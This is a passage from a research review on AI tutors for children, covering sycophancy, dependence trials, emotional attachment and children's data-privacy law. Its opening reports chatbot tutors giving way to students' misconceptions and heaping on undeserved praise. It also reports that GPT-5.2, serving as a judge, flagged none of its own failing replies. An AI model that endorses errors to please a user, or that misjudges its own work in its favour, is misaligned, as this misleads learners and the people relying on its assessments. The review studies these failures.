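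The true rate in this test was probably higher than 14%. The two models also acted as judges, and people reviewed every case on which they disagreed. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, although the final labels counted 322 of them as giving way. People also checked a sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that ten had given way. If that sample is typical, the overall rate would be about 23%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the students were scripts, so neither figure shows how often children now meet this problem.

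Softening a correction is sometimes good teaching. A discouraged child may learn more from "you're right that we need to add something here" than from a flat "no". The test counted a reply as a failure only if it endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. It is hard to tell acceptable softening from failure, which partly explains why the judges disagreed so often.

Even a child who applies no pressure can influence a chatbot's answer. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, was up to 15% more accurate when a student mentioned the correct answer, and less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. This effect, which was weaker in more capable models, would help students who already know the answer and harm those who don't.

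Too much praise is a separate fault, because a tutor can correct a mistake and still call the attempt brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines praise as excessive when it exceeds what the situation warrants, as in congratulating an engineer on simple arithmetic. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback it analysed and warns that indiscriminate praise can seem insincere. This is thin evidence about children, who may need more encouragement than university students. But if a tutor praises every answer, its praise can't show a child which answers were good.

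EDUARDO's correctness gate fails a dialogue if the tutor confirms a wrong step, which should discourage the tutor from agreeing with mistakes. However, the simulated student was instructed to collaborate with a more knowledgeable teacher, so the tutor probably faced little of the pressure that made GPT-5.2 and Claude give in. Developers could include simulated students in the training dialogues who insist, plead or quote their notes.

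### Study modes

Companies already offer students guarded chatbots, such as OpenAI's study mode and Google's Guided Learning. Google has also trained a family of models for teaching, called LearnLM. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested a 2025 version, it gave the solution in only 0.9% of dialogues, but the simulated student's success rate rose by only 4 percentage points. They suggest that LearnLM had learned to withhold too much.

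A classroom trial in Britain, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), gave no sign that LearnLM withheld too much help. Human tutors supervised LearnLM and approved most of its messages. Students it had helped got the first question of the next unit right 66% of the time, compared with 61% for those helped by a human tutor alone. The margins of error overlap, so LearnLM may have been no better than the human tutors. The version of LearnLM and the conditions differed from those in the test with a simulated student, and human supervision may have prevented some failures. Still, a developer who had relied on the simulated student might have rejected a tutor that worked reasonably well with real students.

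However well it is trained, a study mode can guide a child only while she is using it. If it keeps asking questions she can't answer, she may look for the solution in an ordinary search engine or chatbot. Offering a worked step after two or three failed attempts gives away part of the problem, but she may then stay to finish it.

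## Dependence: what students can do without the tutor

A student who gets every fraction sum right with a tutor's help may still be unable to add fractions alone. She depends on the tutor if she needs it to get the answers right, or if she uses it instead of trying herself. Some dependence is harmless because it fades as she learns, but it becomes a problem when the tutor's help keeps her from learning to work without it.

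### How help becomes dependence

A tutor's help can replace the effort that would have taught a student something. If she asks for the answer to 1/2 + 1/3 and types in 5/6, she never has to find a common denominator. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) argues that learning with AI depends on both the information the assistant provides and how the user and the assistant divide the reasoning.

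A child may not notice that she can do less without the tutor, because her sums keep coming out right and people tend to mistake smooth practice for learning. In rojasc's *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a university teacher reports a mild case of this after comparing two sections of a course over a semester. The students who could use AI felt more confident and efficient, but did no better on supervised exams than those who could not. With only two sections, other differences between the groups could have affected either result.

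She may also get used to instant answers and give up sooner when she has to work alone, which would give her even less practice.

To detect dependence, researchers measure students' performance twice, first while they practise with the tool and later with it switched off. Both times, they compare the students with a control group that never had the tool, because almost anyone does worse when help is removed, and a drop between practice and test is therefore weak evidence of dependence. If the students with the tool score above the control group in practice and below it on the test, the tool has improved their performance in practice but harmed their learning. This can happen without their forgetting anything, if they learned less than the control group in the same time.

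### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a trial of this kind with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school. The trial ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

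*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes sessions in which the teacher first explained a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then practised, and finally took an exam without laptops, books or notes, on problems that used the same concepts. Practice and exam both counted towards their grades, and independent graders marked the papers.

The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. The control group used textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that looked like ordinary ChatGPT and was instructed only to act as a mathematics tutor. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but followed instructions that teachers had helped to design. The researchers supplied it with the correct solutions, and it gave students hints one step at a time instead of answers.

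| Group | Practice score compared with the control group | Exam score compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

A gain of 127% is possible only if the control group earned less than about 44% of the available marks, so the practice problems were hard for students with only a textbook. The GPT Tutor group had the highest practice scores, followed by the GPT Base group and then the textbook group, but the textbook group tied for first on the exam.

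Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer. The chatbot's answers were right only 51% of the time, and students often copied the wrong ones too. So the harm could have come from copying instead of practising, from learning wrong methods, or from both. Today's chatbots seldom get such problems wrong, which would reduce the harm from learning wrong methods but make copying more tempting.

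GPT Tutor had two advantages over GPT Base, its hints and its correct solutions, so the trial does not show how much the guardrail alone helped. Testing a third chatbot that had the solutions and could reveal them would have separated the effect of the guardrail from the effect of the solutions.

The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those who used GPT Base believed they had learned as much as the control group, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better, though their exam scores were no higher. A school relying on a student survey would have concluded that GPT Base was harmless and that GPT Tutor was better than the textbook.

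The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured what students could do minutes after practising. The loss might have shrunk if they revised the material later, or grown if they moved on to topics that built on it. There is some evidence that such losses can last. *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by André Barcaui in which people who had studied new material with AI tended to remember less of it weeks later. The Turkish trial also covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were new to the students.

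### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it every solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

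Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggests that the participant did not want to try.

On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12. People who could not add fractions might still have passed that check with the chatbot's help, so the AI group probably kept more of its weakest members.

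A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, replaced this check with a short test that everyone took unaided at the start. The gap was smaller this time, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the other group 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A further experiment on reading comprehension showed the same general pattern. The evidence that scores fall is therefore stronger than the evidence that people give up sooner.

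The second experiment also asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Later problems solved | Later problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, much as the students with GPT Tutor did in Turkey. Most of the loss was among those who took answers. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the less motivated may have copied more and tried less later, although the groups did not differ significantly on the opening test.

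It is hard to know how far this applies to children. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and part of the effect may have been irritation at losing the chatbot. The adults were also paid the same however well they did, whereas a child with an upcoming test has a reason to keep trying. But a child who uses a tutor every day has far more time to form a habit of relying on it.

### Help on demand

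*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025), a three-month study of chess clubs, followed such a habit as it formed. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's publication, describes the study, in which more than 200 students practised on an app. According to the study's *Research platform overview*, they played against a chess program set to their level, and the app alerted them when a position had a best move worth finding. Both groups received these automatic alerts, but one group could also ask for more help at any time, including the best move itself.

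The students with only automatic tips improved by 64%, and those with the extra button improved by 30%. The gap remained when the researchers retested them weeks after training ended.

At first students used the button sparingly. By the end of the three months, they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. Strong players overused it too, and those who played for the love of chess showed only somewhat more restraint.

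Unlike the Turkish students, they knew what was happening. One told the researchers that the button "won't win me games against humans later on". An article in INSEAD Knowledge, published by Poulidis's business school, also describes the students as fully aware that they relied on it too much. Students can therefore become more dependent without false confidence, and explaining to children how learning works may not be enough to prevent this.

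Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests per session. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tested neither, since it compared having a help button with not having one. The button also gave away the move. A button that produced a guiding question might do less harm, partly because students would press it less often. Khanmigo responded with guiding questions, and students in Tennessee seldom used it after a mistake.

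*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports the idea that small obstacles to asking for help matter. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when asking was easier. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, though people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask.

There is also evidence against restricting help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text before an exam with a reward for doing well. Some had only the text, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unlimited access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait.

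The task may explain the difference. A chess player who presses the button is given the decision she was supposed to practise making. A student who asks what a sentence in a textbook means still has to understand and remember the reply, and making her wait may only prolong her confusion. Twenty-five minutes was also too short for a habit to form as it did in the chess clubs. A fractions tutor could apply this distinction by explaining the word "denominator" at once but waiting for the student to attempt 1/2 + 1/3 before helping with it.

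### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant before offering it to all students, and the results looked alarming. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The team, led by Jing Liu, who also led the Goblins study, randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant to their courses. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on each course's materials.

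Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

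But only about 15% of the students with access tried the assistant, and Bartanen (2026), an education professor, notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that about 40% of those students had a single session. If using the assistant had caused the whole loss of 0.37 SD, users would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take an average student nearly to the bottom of the class. Bartanen argues that we should expect no effect from so little use.

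If the result is real, something other than the assistant's replies must therefore explain most of it. With only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could make a large difference. Participation also depends on how many discussions and quizzes an instructor sets. An official AI tool may also have made students more willing to use other chatbots. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that students had access to those chatbots throughout. The university's provost told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study," and the university has held back from a wider release.

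The requests students did make were the kind that can lead to dependence. About 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it on at the end of the term. The trial therefore provides little evidence about guarded tutors. Its subjects were also adults who chose their own courses and study habits.

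### The Sierra Leone trial

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that tested a guarded chatbot inside lessons that teachers planned and found a gain of 0.258 SD. The trial included 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Guided Learning for two of their four weekly periods over eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons. Teachers of both groups received the same one-day training.

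In a Guided Learning lesson, the teacher introduced the goals, then had students work in pairs with Gemini on a shared device, starting from prompts the teacher had prepared. Afterwards the class discussed what they had found and the teacher summed up. Students mainly sought answers in only 5% of conversations, and only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a solution outright.

Oxford MeasurEd, an outside contractor, wrote and ran the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Students who had come to rely on the chatbot for answers would probably not have outscored the other classes on such a test. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The test also came soon after the lessons, which ended on 5 December 2025. Data collection finished five days later, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register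 trials.

Google also reports a gain of 0.380 SD for students who completed the planned 12 hours. That figure is close to 0.258 divided by 0.69, the share of students who reached 12 hours, and it assumes that students who fell short gained nothing. Google's estimate of 0.016 SD per hour would give about 0.19 SD for 12 hours, half the reported gain.

Students with higher starting scores gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting score, so a student one SD above average would have gained about 0.45 SD and a student one SD below about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that low motivation and difficulty with reading or computers held weaker students back. A child who reads slowly may learn little from a tutor that teaches through written questions, even if the questions are good. In the Taipei trial, by contrast, beginners gained the most.

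The average gain cannot be attributed entirely to the chatbot. Teachers said that Gemini had added to their knowledge and given them new ways to teach familiar topics, which could also have improved the rest of their lessons.

### What could explain the different results

The trials differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | Students | Teacher's part | Answers on request? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
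| Turkey, GPT Base | Grades 9 to 11 | Taught the topic, then students practised with the chatbot | Yes | 17% lower on the exam |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Grades 9 to 11 | The same | No, hints | No difference on the exam |
| Maryland | Undergraduates | Added the assistant to the course website | Yes, in most courses | Final grades 0.37 SD lower |
| Sierra Leone | Grades 7 and 8, aged 13 or older | Planned and led each lesson | Rarely | Test scores 0.258 SD higher |

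Age explains little of this. The Sierra Leonean students were the youngest and did best, but the Turkish high-school students with GPT Base did badly and the university students in the economics experiment gained. None of these trials gave the same tool to different age groups. They also provide almost no evidence about ten-year-olds. The trials that Robinson and colleagues ran with elementary-school children could not provide it either, because the children spent so little time with the tutor.

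Guardrails fit the pattern better, since both losses occurred where students could easily get answers. Of the three trials, only the Turkish one compared a guarded chatbot with an open one. Its guardrail, together with the correct solutions, prevented a loss but didn't produce a gain, so something else must have contributed to the gain in Sierra Leone.

Teachers are the most likely explanation for the difference between the Turkish and Sierra Leonean results. In both countries, teachers taught the topic first. Turkish students then worked with the chatbot on their own, while in Sierra Leone a discussion followed, so a pair who had copied an answer might have to explain it in front of the class. But a teacher's presence does not guarantee a benefit. Khanmigo had guardrails and students used it in supervised sessions, yet the gain was no larger than practice without a chatbot could explain.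 In the NUMI experiment, the AI tutor showed a possible benefit only when combined with the mastery rule. The British trial, in which human tutors checked LearnLM's messages, had better results, but it too tested the chatbot and the supervision together, so their effects can't be separated.

A tutor's effect also depends on what it replaces. Turkish students without a chatbot solved textbook problems, which is good practice that a chatbot can easily undermine. In Sierra Leone, students without the tutor had ordinary lessons, and qualified teachers are scarce there, so there was more room for improvement.

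Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. The Turkish students took their exam minutes after practice and the Sierra Leonean students took their test within days, while Maryland's final grades reflected a whole semester and each instructor's marking. Without knowing how widely the Turkish scores varied, we can't tell whether scoring 17% below the control group is a bigger loss than 0.37 SD.

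*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a broader review from Stanford, found similar results. Of more than 800 papers collected by October 2025, 20 had strong evidence of cause and effect. AI tools improved students' work while students had access to them, but effects on unaided work were mixed. Tools with guardrails looked more promising than general chatbots. None of the strong studies of students came from American schools.

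The evidence is growing quickly. When Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review with research published up to June 2026, the count rose to 52. The SCALE Initiative, the Stanford group that publishes the review, says five of the new studies involved students in American schools, but warns against generalising from them to American schools as a whole.

A trial could separate the effect of the guardrail from that of the teacher by varying both in the same schools. Some classes would use an open chatbot and others a guarded one. Within each group, some teachers would lead the lesson while others left students to work alone. An unaided test a month later would show whether the guardrail still matters when a teacher leads, and whether it is enough when students work alone.

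### Attachment to a tutor's voice or character

A child could learn fractions well from a tutor and still come to rely on it emotionally, for companionship or reassurance. A mathematics test taken without the tutor would not reveal this. The signs would be turning to the tutor instead of a friend or teacher when upset, or becoming distressed when the company changed the tutor's voice or withdrew its character.

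Evidence about children's emotional dependence on tutors is scarce. The talking cartoon teacher in Goblins may have drawn children to the site, and Liu told Barshay that it "was like talking to your own teacher". But children can want to use a tutor without needing it emotionally, and the study's results cover use and test scores, not emotional need.

Teachers in Sierra Leone said students rushed to class and pressed for more time with Gemini. That is also weak evidence of attachment, because the students worked in pairs in teacher-led lessons, and the novelty of the devices may have excited them. Heavy use is weak evidence too. In the chess clubs, students with the help button used it more over time but reported lower engagement, and many said it made the experience less enjoyable.

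The Maryland trial bears more directly on the worry that a tutor might replace people. In the classes that had the assistant, users were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer questions and sending them fewer messages. But these were adults asking about their courses, and the students who chose to use the assistant may already have differed from the others. For a shy ten-year-old, asking a tutor could be a step towards asking the teacher or a way to avoid asking the teacher.

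Fesler and colleagues found that causal studies had left children's social and emotional development "largely unexamined". They also noted that children use AI companions outside school, which could make it hard to tell where an attachment began. The tutor trials described here do not show how many children become attached, at what age the risk is greatest, or whether giving the tutor a voice increases it.

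A trial could give every child the same lessons but add a voice and a character to the tutor for a randomly chosen half. After a term, researchers would ask the children whom they go to for help and comfort, then switch the tutor off for a week and compare how the two groups reacted. Meanwhile, designers can leave out the features with the least teaching value, such as having a fractions tutor tell a child that it missed her.

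## Collecting and keeping children's data: consent, use and retention

A tutor can estimate what a child knows about fractions only from records of what she has done. It could keep one number per skill, or every word she has typed or spoken. Developers who want to teach better usually have reasons to keep more data, but privacy law discourages it.

### What a tutor records

| Record | What it helps the tutor estimate | What else it can reveal |
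|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | Whether she knows a skill | How far behind her grade she is |
| Response times and hint requests | Whether she is guessing, stuck or gaming the system | When she works, and possibly a reading difficulty |
| Chats | Why she made a mistake | Anything she mentions about her family, health or friends |
| Voice recordings | How well she reads aloud or explains a step | Who she is, and who else is in the room |
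| Written work | How she builds an argument | Her opinions and home life |

Bayesian knowledge tracing needs very little of this data, because the tutor could delete each answer after using it to update its estimate and keep only the new number. But the designers might later discover that the guess rate for an exercise should have been 0.5 instead of 0.2. They could then correct the girl's estimate from 0.98 to 0.81 if they still had her three right answers, but not reliably if they had kept only the 0.98.

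Developers want records from many children because finding out which hints work can take hundreds of students per hint. To measure what a child remembers after a month, the software must still be able to identify her then. Developers of chatbot tutors want chats with real students because simulated students seldom make the same mistakes. Even checking whether a tutor treats children unfairly may require information about their backgrounds that a cautious vendor would rather not hold.

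### Who consents in the United States

The main federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers commercial websites and apps directed to children under 13, or whose operators know they are collecting personal information from such children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a rule, which it amended in April 2025 (FTC, 2025). Before collecting a child's personal information, an operator must tell parents what it collects and get their consent, by a method that makes it likely that the person agreeing is the parent. Parents can later see the information, have it deleted and stop further collection. The operator also can't make a child provide more information than an activity reasonably requires.

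Asking every parent for consent works badly in a classroom. If each of 25 parents has a 95% chance of returning a form, the chance that all of them do is about 28%. Some commenters on the first version of the rule raised this problem, and in 1999 the FTC answered that a school could act as the parents' agent. The operator tells the school what information it will collect and how it will use that information, and if the school agrees, the operator may presume that the school has the parents' consent. The operator may presume this only if it uses the information for education and for no other commercial purpose. A parent may therefore be presumed to have consented to a tutor that they first hear about from their child.

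This arrangement still rests on guidance. The FTC's FAQ, *Complying with COPPA* (2015), says it represents the views of FTC staff and does not bind the Commission. The commissioners issued their own policy statement on educational technology in 2022. In January 2024, the FTC proposed writing the school exception into the rule itself (FTC, 2024). A vendor would have needed a written agreement with the school, according to the law firm Sidley's *FTC Proposes Significant and Sweeping Changes to COPPA and Requests Public Comment*.

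The FTC left the proposed school-consent exception out of the 2025 amendments, saying that the Department of Education planned to revise its student-privacy regulations and that the two sets of rules might conflict. K-12 Dive reports that the FTC will meanwhile keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance, so districts can still consent in place of parents. In *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, the privacy organisation PIPC called the FTC's reason "a flimsy excuse" and argued that without school consent, parents would have to judge complicated risks themselves. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Kids' Privacy Rule Update Leaves EdTech, Students in Limbo* (2025) reports that educators and companies praised the proposal, while some on the parents' side opposed it.

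COPPA does not cover many of the tutors and students described so far. The FTC has no authority over most non-profits, and Khan Academy and CK-12 are both non-profits. The law also covers only children under 13, so it would not have protected the high-school students in the Turkish and Taipei trials even if they had been American. In August 2026, Congress was still debating COPPA 2.0, a bill to protect teenagers, according to WGAU's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026).

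### What a vendor may do with the data

A school can authorise a vendor to use a girl's answers to choose her next fraction sum, because that is the service the school wanted. But according to FTC guidance quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *COPPA Webinar Meeting Notes* (2017), the school can act for parents only within the school context. A vendor that also wants to use her answers "for its own commercial purposes", such as selling her things, has to ask her parents.

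Improving the product falls between these two cases. A better fractions tutor serves education, but it also makes the vendor money. The FTC's 2024 proposal would have largely settled how to treat such improvements. JD Supra quotes its definition of a "school-authorized education purpose", which included "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" the school-authorised service. Sidley read the definition as allowing product development directly related to that service. The FTC later dropped the definition along with the school exception.

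The 2025 amendments address AI training only when an operator discloses a child's personal information to a third party. The operator now needs separate consent from the parent for that disclosure, unless it is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC states that disclosures to "train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. A vendor that passes a child's chats to another company for training therefore needs the parent's specific consent, and can't deny the child access to the tutor if the parent refuses.

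The statement does not cover a vendor that trains its own model on chats it already holds. That vendor still needs valid consent to collect and use the chats, and it has to state the purpose. It does not need the separate consent, which applies to disclosure to third parties. The distinction makes some sense, because a parent can keep track of one company more easily than several, but it also favours large companies that build both the tutor and the underlying model.

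Many tutor vendors use another company's language model, and that company has to receive the chats to generate replies. The rule does not treat a company as a third party if it only supports the operator's internal operations, so sharing chats for this purpose probably needs no separate consent. Separate consent is needed if the model company also keeps the chats to train its own products.

Under a narrow exception, an operator may collect a recording of a child's voice without parental consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond to the child's request, and deletes it immediately afterwards. The exception suits voice search better than a tutor with named accounts. A vendor that saved the recordings to improve its speech recognition would no longer qualify.

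### How long a vendor may keep it

Since 22 April 2026, companies have had to comply with stricter retention rules. A vendor may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes that justified collecting it, and never indefinitely. The vendor must also publish a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it.

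Several companies and trade groups had asked for exceptions. Some wanted to keep children's game scores and creations permanently because players expect to find them again. The FTC refused, but it allows a company to keep information for a fixed time after a child last uses the service if it can justify this and says so in its policy.

The rule sets no maximum retention period. A vendor could easily justify keeping a girl's answers long enough to test her a month later, and perhaps long enough to see whether her fourth-grade work on fractions helps her with algebra in seventh. The limit depends heavily on how the vendor describes its purposes, and the FTC confirmed that these can include improving the service and personalising content. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, had proposed letting companies keep only what was necessary and proportionate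 to provide the service the child or parent had requested. That test would have made it much harder for a vendor to keep old chats for developing its next product. The FTC declined to adopt it, saying the rule's other limits were sufficient.

### School records and state law

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) regulates schools, not vendors, and covers students of all ages. It generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses personal information from a student's education records, but KRDO notes that schools may use outside contractors and online services under certain conditions.

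Schools usually treat the vendor as a "school official". Under the FERPA regulations, the vendor must do work that the school would otherwise use its own employees for, and the school must keep direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records. The vendor can use them only for the purpose the school shared them for. A fractions tutor fits this description quite well, because a teacher would otherwise mark the sums and choose the next ones, but training a product for other customers does not fit well, since no school would employ staff to do that.

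"Direct control" is hard to achieve in practice. A district can write it into a contract, but it has few ways to see what a vendor does on its own servers.

California has one of the stronger state laws, the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, which took effect in 2016. It applies directly to companies whose products are designed, marketed and mainly used for schools. These companies may not sell students' information, target advertising at students, or build student profiles for anything other than school purposes. They must also delete students' information if the school asks. But the law lets them use the information to improve their own products, and its wording on this is nearly the same as the definition that the FTC later proposed and dropped. The law also exempts general-audience services, so it does not protect a child who uses an ordinary chatbot for homework.

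In late 2026, some of the new protections came from agreements instead of legislation. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that in September Microsoft became the latest company to accept a national teachers' union's rules for data contracts. Anthropic made a student-privacy agreement with teachers' unions in November (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law". Until they are, companies that have not signed are not obliged to follow them.

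AASA's *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department has issued an opinion on parents' access to school records under FERPA and their consent to school surveys. Parents who can see the records behind an AI tutor's low estimate of their child have a chance to challenge it.

### Consent in Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, and consent is only one of six. A state school that assigns a tutor usually relies on another, "public task", which covers work the law assigns to public bodies. The school then doesn't need each parent's consent, though it must tell parents, and they can object.

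The GDPR requires a parent's consent when an online service is offered directly to a child under 16 and relies on consent as its legal basis for processing data. Each country may lower the age to as little as 13, and the UK chose 13 in its Data Protection Act 2018. A ten-year-old who downloads a mathematics app at home may therefore need a parent's consent, even though she could use the same app at school without it.

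When a school assigns a tutor, the school is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is a "processor", which follows the school's instructions. A vendor that decides to train its own model on the chats becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own lawful basis. It could claim a legitimate interest in improving its product, but it would have to weigh that interest against the child's, and the GDPR calls for particular care with children. In practice, American and European law both let a school authorise the use of data for ordinary teaching without a signature from every parent, and both make it harder for the vendor to use the data for its own purposes.

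The GDPR and COPPA differ in what they cover. As the FTC noted in its 2024 proposal, the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That includes a tutor's estimate that a particular girl has a 0.3 chance of knowing how to add fractions. COPPA covers information that an operator collects from a child, so it applies less clearly to an estimate that software calculates about her.

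### Edmodo, Illuminate and PowerSchool

Edmodo ran online classrooms where teachers could hold discussions and give quizzes. The company estimated that about 600,000 children under 13 used it in 2020, according to the FTC. In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo of using children's information for advertising without parents' consent. In its terms, Edmodo told teachers that they were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA, and it offered them a sample permission slip but no working link to it. The FTC also alleged that Edmodo kept children's information indefinitely until at least 2020, when it adopted a two-year limit.

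The proposed order included a $6 million penalty, or about $10 for each of those children, but the FTC suspended the penalty because Edmodo could not pay. The company had already shut down in the United States, but the order's other terms would apply if it returned, including a one-year limit on keeping children's information and a ban on using schools as go-betweens to get parents' consent. The case showed that a vendor can't pass its legal duties to a teacher through its terms of service. It is less helpful for deciding whether vendors may use children's data to improve their products, because it dealt with advertising, which is plainly not an educational purpose.

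Illuminate Education, which stored student records for schools, failed to secure them. A hacker got into its databases between late December 2021 and January 2022. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* reports that the hacker had unrestricted access for 13 days. According to the FTC, the hacker could reach the personal data of 10.1 million students, including dates of birth and health-related information. A supplier had warned Illuminate about security weaknesses almost two years before the breach. The FTC also alleged that the company waited nearly two years to tell some districts, which together had more than 380,000 students.

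In November 2025, Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million to settle with California, Connecticut and New York, including $3.25 million to California. The total is about 50 cents for each of the 10.1 million students, although the settlement covered only three states. The FTC's order, which carried no fine, became final on 5 June 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires Illuminate to delete information it doesn't need and to publish a retention schedule. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the final version has stronger limits on data than the first draft, which EPIC had asked for.

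An even larger breach took place in December 2024 at PowerSchool, which sells record systems to schools. Federal prosecutors later said the hacker had threatened to release the data of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Haimson (2026), a critic of the company, notes in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* that many consider it the largest breach of student data in American history and that it affected thousands of New York City students. PowerSchool also recently settled a separate privacy lawsuit for $17.25 million. Even so, a New York City education panel voted in October 2026 to extend a contract with the company for a system that reports staff absences.

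The Illuminate and PowerSchool cases involved ordinary school records, not chatbot tutors. Chats with a tutor could expose a child in other ways, since she may have told it things no school would record. Deleting old records is one of the few protections that still helps when a company's security fails.

### Whether deletion reaches the trained model

If a vendor trains a model on a girl's chats and then deletes the chats, the model's weights don't change, so the model keeps whatever it learned from her.

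How much it matters that a child's data was used to train a model depends on the type of model. Bayesian knowledge tracing summarises thousands of children's answers in four numbers per skill. These numbers reveal almost nothing about any one child, and removing her data would hardly change them. The vendor can also recalculate them cheaply. A large language model can memorise unusual passages from its training text and repeat them. The only sure way to remove one child's influence is to train the model again without her chats, which may be very expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these remove all of her influence.

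An order to delete children's data also covers models built with that data if it is written to do so. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces COPPA Settlement Against Ed Tech Provider* reports that Edmodo had to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with information it had collected from children without proper consent. *FTC Takes Action Against Education Technology Provider Edmodo* gives the deadlines as 60 days for the information and 90 days for the models. The FTC's announcement of the final Illuminate order lists the deletion of unneeded information but does not mention models.

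The difference probably reflects what each company did wrong. The FTC accused Edmodo of collecting information it had no right to, so any model built on that information was also a product of the violation. It accused Illuminate of failing to protect records that schools had given it. On that reasoning, a vendor with valid consent could delete a child's chats on schedule and keep a model trained on them. The FTC's announcements about Edmodo do not name any model the company had to destroy, so the case offers little evidence of how well such an order works.

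In its December 2024 guidance on AI models in general, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order the company to erase the data or, in some cases, the model itself.

### A vendor that wants to train on the chats

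Take an American school district that adopts a chatbot tutor for 1,000 ten-year-olds. The tutor's vendor is a company, and it rents its language model from another company. It would like to use the children's chats for training. Under the federal rules, the answer depends on who does the training and for what product:

| Use of the chats | Whose consent is needed | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
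| The vendor runs the tutor and adapts it to each child | The school's | Clear |
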